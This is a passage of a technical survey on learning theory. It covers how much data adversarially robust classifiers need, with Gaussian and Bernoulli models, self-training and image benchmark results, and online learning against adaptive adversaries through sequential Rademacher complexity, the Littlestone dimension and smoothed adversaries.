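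Given only the sample, a new positive input is normally distributed around μ and a new negative input around −μ, with the same spread. If no coordinate of μ exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract μ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution given the sample, so no predictor can do better than random guessing.

Each coordinate of μ has standard deviation √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d such coordinates is about √(2·log d) times as big. The attack therefore fits within the radius as long as n is small enough. In the theorem, every learner has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) if

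n ≤ ε²σ²/(8·log d).

With σ = c·d^(1/4), the right side is of order ε²√d/log d, which matches the upper bound except for the logarithm.

At moderate dimensions this lower bound is very weak. For d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, the right side is 0.08, so the theorem does not rule out success with even one example. With the same c and ε, it rules out success with ten examples only once d reaches about 700 million. An intermediate formula in the proof gives a stronger bound. At ε = 0.9 and with one example, every learner has an expected robust error of at least 47%, although a learner who knew θ would make almost no robust errors. With two examples, even this bound drops to nearly zero. The proof establishes how the amount of data needed for robustness grows with dimension, but the table above gives a better idea of how large that amount is.

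The adversary in this proof is also weaker than the definition allows. It uses one shift for all positive inputs and the opposite shift for all negative ones, and it chooses them independently of the predictor. The same perturbation works against every learner, which resembles the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. The bound also holds if the adversary can only move the two class means by up to ε per coordinate.

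### Binary inputs and the value of rounding

The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) defines the *sample complexity gap* as the difference between the numbers of examples needed to reach the same robust and clean performance. This gap depends on the distribution and can't be predicted from the clean problem alone. In a second model of Schmidt and colleagues, the *Bernoulli model*, each coordinate of x is +1 or −1 and equals yθⱼ with probability 1/2 + τ, where θ is a corner of the cube {−1, +1}ᵈ. If τ is of order d^(−1/4), one example again gives a clean error of at most 1%. For d = 10,000, a τ of 0.123 is enough, so each coordinate agrees with yθⱼ about 62% of the time.

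Linear classifiers do no better here than in the Gaussian model. When ε is below 3τ, learning a linear classifier with robust error well under 1/2 takes on the order of ε²d/log d examples, which is √d/log d when ε is comparable to τ. When ε is above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data the learner has.

A small nonlinearity that replaces each coordinate with its sign before classification removes the problem. Clean inputs are corners of the cube, and an attack with ε < 1 cannot change the sign of any coordinate, so this rounding recovers the clean input exactly. The one-example linear classifier, applied after rounding, therefore has a robust error of at most 1% for every ε below 1. Rounding cannot recover Gaussian inputs in this way because they fill the whole space.

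Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer and tested it on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white. The network needed far fewer training images to reach the same robust accuracy. At a radius of 0.1, the layer gave nearly the best robustness then known, with no other change to the network or its training. It made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

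### How a gap of √d fits with a distribution-free cost of zero

Hanneke and Shaeiri call their distribution-free theorem particularly striking, given that Schmidt and colleagues had shown that robust learning can require more data. The two results are compatible because the hardest clean problem for halfspaces already requires a great deal of data.

On a different distribution, the inputs to a halfspace in 10,000 dimensions are the 10,000 unit vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, all equally likely. Their labels are independent coin tosses, fixed before the learner draws its sample. A halfspace can realize any such labelling, so the sample gives no information about the labels of unseen vectors. The learner's expected error is half the share of unseen vectors, and bringing it down to 1% takes about 39,000 examples.

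Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε below 0.0001, the number of examples needed stays at 39,000. The learner can set each weight to +1 or −1, using the label where it has seen one and guessing elsewhere. The attack lowers every margin by 10,000·ε, which is less than 1, so it never changes a prediction and the robust error equals the clean error.

| Distribution, d = 10,000 | Examples for 1% clean error | Examples for 1% robust error |
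|---|---|---|
| Unit vectors with arbitrary labels, ε < 0.0001 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| Gaussian model with σ = 5, ε = 0.5 | 1 | about 10 |

A guarantee for all distributions has to be at least as large as the first row in both columns. That is large enough to hide the tenfold gap in the second row and, in general, the gap of order √d, because √d is much smaller than d.

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues asked whether order d examples are still enough to learn a halfspace when an adversary attacks at test time, and whether gaps larger than √d are possible. For norm-bounded attacks, order d examples are enough, because Cullina and colleagues showed that the robust loss class of halfspaces has VC dimension d + 1. The same result limits the gap for halfspaces, since at a fixed accuracy robust learning needs at most order d examples on any distribution.

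Rademacher bounds can also obscure the gap between the clean and robust sample requirements. In the Gaussian example, a typical input has length 510 and a margin of about 100 along the direction of θ. The standard margin bound for clean classification is of order √((510/100)²/n), which falls below 1 only when n exceeds 26, even though one example is enough. A bound that overstates the clean requirement this much cannot show that the robust requirement is larger, so Schmidt and colleagues had to analyse the distribution directly.

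### Inputs without labels

The ten examples in the Gaussian model make the estimate of θ more precise, and nearly all the information they contain about θ is in the inputs. One labelled example gives a classifier with a clean error of 0.004%. The learner can use this classifier to label ten unlabelled inputs, and the probability that all ten labels are right is about 99.9% or more. If they are, averaging these inputs with their guessed labels gives the same robust classifier as ten labelled examples would. This procedure is called *self-training*.

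Four groups independently proposed using unlabelled data for robustness in 2019. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, proved that one labelled example and on the order of d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of 1% in the Gaussian model, for ε up to 1/2. Their learner finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is close to that of θ or −θ, and uses the labelled example to choose the sign. This takes more examples than the √d labelled ones in the earlier theorem, but their theorem does not show that this many are necessary.

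Their more general argument separates errors on clean inputs from changes of prediction under attack:

robust risk ≤ clean risk + probability that the prediction changes within U(x).

The second term needs no labels, so a learner can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. If a class has simple clean losses and complex robust losses, the learner can use unlabelled data, which is easier to get, for the hard part of the problem. That part is still hard, because a learner that minimizes the second term on a finite unlabelled sample needs the sample average to carry over to new inputs, and with the private-point class it may not.

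Jonathan Uesato, Jean-Baptiste Alayrac and colleagues analysed self-training in the Gaussian model, and Yair Carmon and colleagues obtained similar results. As Zhai and colleagues recount, Uesato's group then added unlabelled photographs from the large Tiny Images collection to CIFAR-10 and improved on the best robust accuracy of the time. Unlabelled data also gave them strong gains when they removed most of the labels from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Carmon and colleagues showed that the gains extend to certified robustness, which holds against all attacks within the radius, not only those researchers have tried. In their own experiments, Zhai and colleagues removed labels from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and also found gains.

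Such gains depend on most of the guessed labels being correct and on the extra images resembling the original ones. Both conditions hold by construction in the Gaussian model.

### The gap measured on images

The theory about Gaussian clouds matters more because some trained networks generalize poorly under attack. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network, a common type of deep image classifier, could fit nearly all of the attacked training images but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of clean test images. On MNIST, networks generalized well under attack by 2018, with about 90% robust test accuracy and a small gap between training and test.

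Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on different amounts of data, using nested, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size and attack radius, they recorded the best result over several training radii and network sizes. On all three datasets, networks needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough for both accuracies to level off, and clean accuracy did so much earlier.

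By 2020 and 2021, according to Xiao and colleagues, the best methods reached about 80% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set and 60% on the test set. The gap between the two shrank from about 53 percentage points to 20, but only 13 points of that 33-point reduction came from better test accuracy, and the other 20 came from a worse fit to the training images.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives more recent figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Its most robust CIFAR-10 model, by Amini and colleagues, reaches 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. It therefore misclassifies 6.4% of test images without any attack, and the attack defeats it on another 18.3%. The averages over all the models that Bunzel examined, published between 2018 and 2024, are much lower:

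| Dataset and attack | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. Its lower robust accuracy is consistent with a shortage of data, though 100 classes are also harder to tell apart than 10 even without an adversary.

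*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher robust accuracy, 76.63% on CIFAR-10, for a network that makes random choices at test time and has had no adversarial training. The evaluation used a version of AutoAttack for randomized defences, so the result isn't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. The developers also measured it themselves, and many earlier defences failed against attacks designed for them, so it needs independent testing.

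### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), studied robust overfitting, a substantial decline in robust test accuracy that can begin as adversarial training continues. By contrast, standard image classifiers usually lose little test accuracy if training continues after they have fitted every training image.

Robust test error is robust training error plus the gap. Suppose robust training error falls from 40% halfway through training to 10% at the end, while the gap grows from 10% to 45%. The network is then closer to RERM's goal, but its robust test error has risen from 50% to 55%. One precaution is to set some images aside, measure robust accuracy on them during training, and keep the network from the point where that accuracy was highest.

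Robust overfitting complicates the scarce-data explanation. The network's best and final checkpoints have the same architecture and were trained on the same images, so the difference in their robust accuracy comes from how long training ran. Part of any gap measured at the end of training may therefore be avoidable without more data.

### Data, optimization or model size

In 2018, adversarial training reached a robust training accuracy of 100% on CIFAR-10 but a test accuracy of only 48%, according to *Adversarially Robust Optimization and Generalization*, the slides of a talk by Schmidt. He concludes that optimization succeeds but the model overfits. When Schmidt and his co-authors restarted the attack used in training from 100,000 random points, they found many local maxima with similar losses, which suggests that the attack did not miss perturbations with much higher loss.

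The figures from 2020 and 2021 need a different explanation. With robust accuracy at 80% on the training set and 60% on the test set, closing the gap entirely would still leave 20% of images misclassified under attack, half the current test error. We cannot tell from these two numbers whether the training error comes from the optimizer, the size of the network or deliberate measures against overfitting. An L2 penalty on the weights, for example, narrowed the gap but raised the training error in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

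Larger networks may help. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, concludes that robust training requires both a lot of data and many parameters, because a network needs more parameters the more slowly its output must change with its input. The leaderboard fits this only loosely. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the CIFAR-10 ranks of several wide residual networks, named by depth and width factor. A 94-16 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with the same architecture as Amini and colleagues' model, ranks first. But one 70-16 network is fifth and another is forty-third, while a much smaller 28-10 network is ninth. Differences in training must account for much of this.

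Details of the architecture affect robustness even when the dataset stays the same. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a change to the activations of an 18-layer network raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.99% but modestly reduced its clean accuracy. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite findings that smooth activation functions can outperform the ReLU in adversarial training.

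The strongest evidence for a shortage of data is the SVHN experiment, because it varied the number of images and kept the best result over several network sizes and training radii for each number. It shows that more data helps the networks and training methods of 2018, but not how many images the task itself requires. The Gaussian lower bound does give a requirement for its task, but it assumes a learner with no advance knowledge of θ. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may have less noise than their model, and that a learner with suitable prior knowledge could need fewer examples. A convolutional network has some of this knowledge built in, because it applies the same filters across the whole image. The thresholding layer on MNIST added more, and it reduced the number of images needed without adding capacity to the network.

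## When the adversary chooses the whole sequence

In all the results so far, the inputs came from the clean distribution D, and the adversary could only move each one within its perturbation set. In *online learning* there is no D, and the adversary may choose every input. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) develops a second adversarial version of Rademacher complexity for this setting. For some very simple classes, this complexity does not shrink as the learner sees more examples.

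### Regret

The game lasts T rounds. In round t the adversary chooses an input xₜ, the learner predicts its label, possibly at random, and the adversary reveals the label yₜ. The adversary may base each choice on everything that happened in earlier rounds. It may also label inputs inconsistently, so no learner can guarantee a small number of mistakes. The theory instead compares the learner with the best fixed predictor in hindsight, using the *regret*

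(learner's mistakes) − min over h in H of (mistakes of h on the same T examples).

If the learner makes 1,200 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and the best member of H makes 1,000, the regret is 200. A class is *online learnable* if some learner's expected regret per round goes to zero against every adversary as T grows. The learner may be improper, meaning its predictions need not agree with any single member of H.

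### Random signs that choose the next point

In the ghost-sample proof, random signs determined which point of each pair belonged to the training sample. If an adversary picks later inputs in response to earlier ones, swapping the points in an early pair can change every input after it. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) points out that there are then 2ᵗ possible histories after t rounds.

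Rakhlin and colleagues keep track of all these versions with a binary tree. The root holds the first input, and each node has one child for the sign +1 and one for −1. The input in round t is therefore a function xₜ(σ₁, …, σₜ₋₁) of the earlier signs. The *sequential Rademacher complexity* of a class G is

SeqRad_T(G) = sup over trees of E_σ [ sup over g in G of (1/T) Σₜ σₜ g(xₜ(σ₁, …, σₜ₋₁)) ].

If all nodes at the same depth hold the same point, the signs do not affect the inputs, and the expected value is the ordinary Rademacher complexity on those T points. The sequential complexity is therefore at least as large as the ordinary complexity on any sample of size T.

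For predictors with values ±1 and regret counted in mistakes, Rakhlin and colleagues proved bounds equivalent to

½·SeqRad_T(H) ≤ (best achievable regret)/T ≤ SeqRad_T(H),

where the best achievable regret is the expected regret of the best learner against the worst adversary. For the lower bound, the adversary walks down a tree and labels each input with a fresh coin toss, which also selects the next node. Every learner errs on half the rounds on average. A predictor h makes (T − Σₜ σₜh(xₜ))/2 mistakes, so the best one beats the learner by half of T times the complexity on that tree.

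The proof of the upper bound uses the minimax theorem, which lets the learner respond to the adversary's probability distribution in each round, and then a sequential version of the ghost-sample argument. This proves that a good learner exists but does not construct one. Together, the upper and lower bounds show that a class is online learnable exactly when its sequential complexity goes to zero.

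### Bisection on the unit interval

Let H be the class of thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, which predict +1 from some point upwards. Its VC dimension is 1. On n distinct points, the threshold that best fits a set of random signs is at the lowest point of a random walk, so the ordinary Rademacher complexity is about 1.6/√n, or 0.016 for 10,000 points.

The sequential complexity is very different. Put 1/2 at the root of the tree. After a sign of +1, the next input is the midpoint of the interval to the left, and after −1 it is the midpoint of the interval to the right. The signs +1, −1, −1, +1 give the following path:

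| Round | Input | Sign | Thresholds that match all signs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +1 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −1 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | −1 | 3/8 to 1/2 |
| 4 | 7/16 | +1 | 3/8 to 7/16 |

Each round halves the interval but never empties it, so for any sequence of signs, some threshold matches them all. The sequential complexity is therefore 1, the largest possible value, for every T. Over 10,000 rounds, every learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average against this adversary, although some threshold makes none. The adversary does not need to watch the learner, and in the version of the proof in *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023), it tosses all its coins before the game starts.

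Now suppose that the inputs are independent and uniform and a threshold determines the labels. A learner that always uses some threshold consistent with the past makes fewer than 20 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds. It can be wrong only when an input falls in the gap between the largest negative and the smallest positive example so far, and after n examples this gap has an average length of at most 2/(n + 1). The bisecting adversary places every input inside the gap, even though by round 21 the gap is about a millionth of the interval and a uniform input would land there only about once in a million draws.

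### Littlestone dimension

The *Littlestone dimension* of H is the depth of the deepest tree for which every sequence of signs has a matching predictor in H. According to *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020), Nick Littlestone defined it in 1988, and Shai Ben-David and colleagues later named it after him. It is at least as large as the VC dimension, whose definition allows only trees with the same point at every node of a given depth. The Littlestone dimension is infinite for thresholds on the interval.

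If the Littlestone dimension of H is a finite number L and some member of H fits all the labels, a learner can limit its mistakes to L. For each input, it predicts the label that would leave the remaining predictors with the larger dimension. The dimension then falls by at least one with every mistake. (If both labels left it unchanged, we could join the two trees under the current input and get a tree deeper than the dimension allows.) If we don't assume a perfect predictor exists, the best achievable regret is of order √(L·T). *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) proved this by bounding the sequential Rademacher complexity, which removed a logarithmic factor from earlier bounds.

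Thresholds have infinite dimension only if inputs can have unlimited precision. To bisect for 10,000 rounds, the adversary needs numbers with about 10,000 binary digits. If inputs have only 32 binary digits, the dimension is 32, and a learner makes at most 32 mistakes when some threshold fits the labels.

Removing the jump also helps. Rakhlin and colleagues show that *ramp functions*, which change from one value to the other along a slope of fixed steepness, are online learnable under the absolute loss. Once the adversary's inputs are very close together, a ramp function gives them nearly equal scores.

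They also proved that neural networks are online learnable if the weights entering each neuron have bounded ℓ1 norm. Their bound falls roughly as 1/√T, but its constants are large. The quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1, yet for a two-layer network with ten inputs of size at most 1, and with all norm limits and slopes equal to 1, the bound is still above one million after 10,000 rounds.

### Adversaries with limited precision

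In a follow-up paper, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, added random noise to each of the adversary's inputs. For thresholds and uniform noise of total width γ, they bound the regret by

2 + √(2T·(4·log T + log(1/γ))).

With T = 10,000 and γ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 1,010 mistakes. Even with γ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it is about 2,310, well below the 5,000 that the bisecting adversary forces without noise.

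The proof divides the interval into bins much narrower than the noise. With high probability, no two noisy inputs fall into the same bin, whatever inputs the adversary chooses. Thresholds at the edges of the bins then produce every labelling of the inputs that the full class can. The full class therefore behaves like a finite class whose size enters the bound only through a logarithm. The labels can still be adversarial, because the noise affects only the inputs.

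Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, extended this to every class of finite VC dimension d. Their adversary chooses a probability distribution in each round, which may depend on the past, and nature draws the input from it. The distribution must be *smooth*, meaning that its density is at most 1/s times that of the uniform distribution. If s = 0.01, for instance, the adversary must spread its probability over at least 1% of the space. (The literature writes σ for s.) Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

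√(T·d·log(T/(ds))) + d·log(T/(ds)),

and some classes come close to this limit.

Earlier work had obtained such a bound only for adversaries that fix all their distributions in advance. Haghtalab and colleagues handle adaptive adversaries by embedding their inputs in a larger independent sample. In each round, they draw k uniform points and accept each with a probability proportional to the adversary's density at that point. The first accepted point has exactly the adversary's chosen distribution. Each point is accepted with probability s, so when s = 0.01, k = 2,000 points almost certainly include an accepted one. All 10,000 inputs of the game then lie among 20 million independent uniform points.

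For thresholds, the learner can use a grid with spacing 10⁻⁷. With 20 million uniform points, no gap in the grid is likely to contain more than about 15 of them, so some grid threshold does nearly as well as the best threshold. A weighted vote over the ten million grid thresholds adds at most 284 to the regret. Together, these come to roughly 300 mistakes, or 3% of the rounds.

This learner has to know that the smoothness is relative to the uniform distribution. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement with a method that runs ERM once per round. Ordinary ERM can fail even with only one possible input and just the two constant predictors in H. The adversary can always reveal the label opposite to ERM's prediction, so ERM errs in every round while the better constant errs in at most half. The method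 avoids this by adding a random normal multiple of each past prediction to the quantity that ERM minimizes, with fresh random numbers every round.

Their regret is of order d√(T/s) up to logarithms, which is optimal except for a factor of √d. Not knowing the base distribution makes the bound much larger when s is small, because 1/s now appears under a square root instead of inside a logarithm. With d = 1 and s equal to one millionth, the bound is vacuous for at least the first million rounds.

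Other recent work changes the constraint on the adversary. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) characterizes which families of permitted distributions make a class learnable, using a version of Littlestone's tree with a distribution at each node instead of a point. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) assumes that the learner has an approximate simulator of the whole process. This allows much stronger dependence between inputs than smoothness does, but the results generally do not cover adversarial labels.

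### A robust predictor as the benchmark

A learner can also face an unrestricted adversary if we compare it with a weaker benchmark. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, judge each h in H by its robust loss within distance γ of xₜ, while the learner only has to be right at xₜ itself. If N balls of radius γ cover the input space, some learner makes at most

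√(T·d·log(eN/d))

more mistakes on average than the smallest total robust loss in H.

The VC dimension is enough because we can replace each input with the centre of a ball that contains it. If h has no robust loss at xₜ, it also gives the correct label at that centre. The learner therefore only has to compete with the labellings that H produces on the N fixed centres, and there are at most (eN/d)ᵈ of these labellings when N is at least d.

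For thresholds with γ equal to one millionth and T = 10,000, the bound is about 380 mistakes. This is consistent with the bisection argument because the benchmark, the smallest total robust loss, is close to 5,000 on that sequence. After about 20 rounds, all further inputs lie within a millionth of the perfect threshold, which then has a robust loss in every round. A threshold farther away gives all these inputs the same label and is wrong on about half of them.

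### Two adversaries, two measures

A test-time attacker can only reach points in U(x), but the learner must fix its predictor before the attack and gets no feedback. An online adversary can choose any input but has to reveal a label after each prediction, so the learner can correct itself. A class can be easy against one and hard against the other, as two classes of VC dimension 1 show:

| Class | Adversarial Rademacher complexity of the 0-1 losses, n = 10,000 | Littlestone dimension |
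|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, inputs moved by up to ε | at most about 0.008 | infinite |
| Private-point predictors h_F on the segment | 0.5 | 1 |

For thresholds, the worst attack moves every positive input left by ε and every negative input right by ε, whatever the threshold. The robust losses are therefore ordinary losses on the shifted sample, and their complexity is half that of the threshold class on the shifted points.

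With the private-point predictors, an online learner can predict +1 until it makes a mistake. Only one member of the class outputs −1 at the point it got wrong, so if some member fits the labels, the learner has found it after one mistake.

### When the learner does not know the perturbation set

Both theories apply when a robust learner does not know U. For example, we may want a classifier to resist every change that people cannot see, but be unable to describe those changes exactly. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) gives the learner an *attack oracle* instead of U. Given a predictor and a labelled example (x, y), the oracle returns a point in U(x) that the predictor misclassifies, or reports that there is none.

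In the realizable setting, an online learner can use this oracle as follows:

1. Go through the n training examples in a cycle and ask the oracle to attack the current predictor on each.
2. When an attack succeeds, give the returned point and the label y to the online learner, which updates its predictor.
3. Stop after n attacks in a row have failed.

Some member of H labels all the returned points correctly, so an online learner for a class of Littlestone dimension L makes at most L updates. The procedure therefore ends after at most n(L + 1) queries, with a predictor that has zero robust loss on the sample. The predictor depends only on the examples that caused updates, so the sample-compression bound used earlier for boosting applies. For L = 32 and n = 10,000, the robust risk is at most about 0.03 with 95% confidence.

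For a fixed accuracy, Montasser and colleagues need on the order of L examples and L² queries. They also prove that a class is robustly learnable in this model, for all perturbation sets, exactly when it is online learnable. Thresholds on the interval are not online learnable, so they are not robustly learnable in this sense, although RERM learns them easily when it is given the distance the attacker can move each input.

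A second algorithm in the 2021 paper needs a number of examples that depends only on d and the dual VC dimension d\*, but its query count is L times a factor exponential in d and d\*. Montasser noted in 2026 that his bagging theorem reduces this factor to a polynomial. The factor L remains, and the 2021 paper proves that on the order of L queries are unavoidable in the realizable setting.

Real attack programs sometimes miss a successful perturbation. If the program does not change, a related algorithm still guarantees low error against that program's future attacks, though not against a better attacker. For an attacker who adapts, Montasser and colleagues let the learner update the deployed predictor after each successful attack, and they count those attacks. The Littlestone dimension limits the number of successful attacks, but the upper and lower bounds may differ exponentially.

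### When the mistakes happen

Unlike guarantees based on uniform convergence, regret bounds do not require test examples to come from the training distribution. But they limit only the total number of mistakes, not when the mistakes happen. A learner with a regret of 300 may be right for the first 9,700 rounds and wrong in the last 300. If one decision matters far more than the rest, the learner may make one of its few mistakes there, especially if it has seen nothing similar before.

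One precaution is to let the learner abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Montasser and colleagues describe a method by Shafi Goldwasser and co-workers that rarely abstains on inputs from the training distribution and makes few errors on arbitrary test inputs. But it may abstain on most test inputs if an adversary chose them.

In *active learning*, the learner looks for inputs on which the remaining predictors disagree and asks for their labels before it has to make a decision. For thresholds, it can use the same bisection as the adversary. Twenty labels chosen this way locate the threshold to within about a millionth of the interval, whereas random examples would need around two million labels for the same precision.

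Other classes have no such informative questions. Suppose H contains the predictor that always outputs +1 and a million variants, each of which outputs −1 at a different single point. If the constant predictor is correct, each answer rules out at most one variant, so the learner needs a million answers to be certain. An online learner makes at most one mistake on this class, but it cannot tell in advance whether the mistake will fall on the most important decision.
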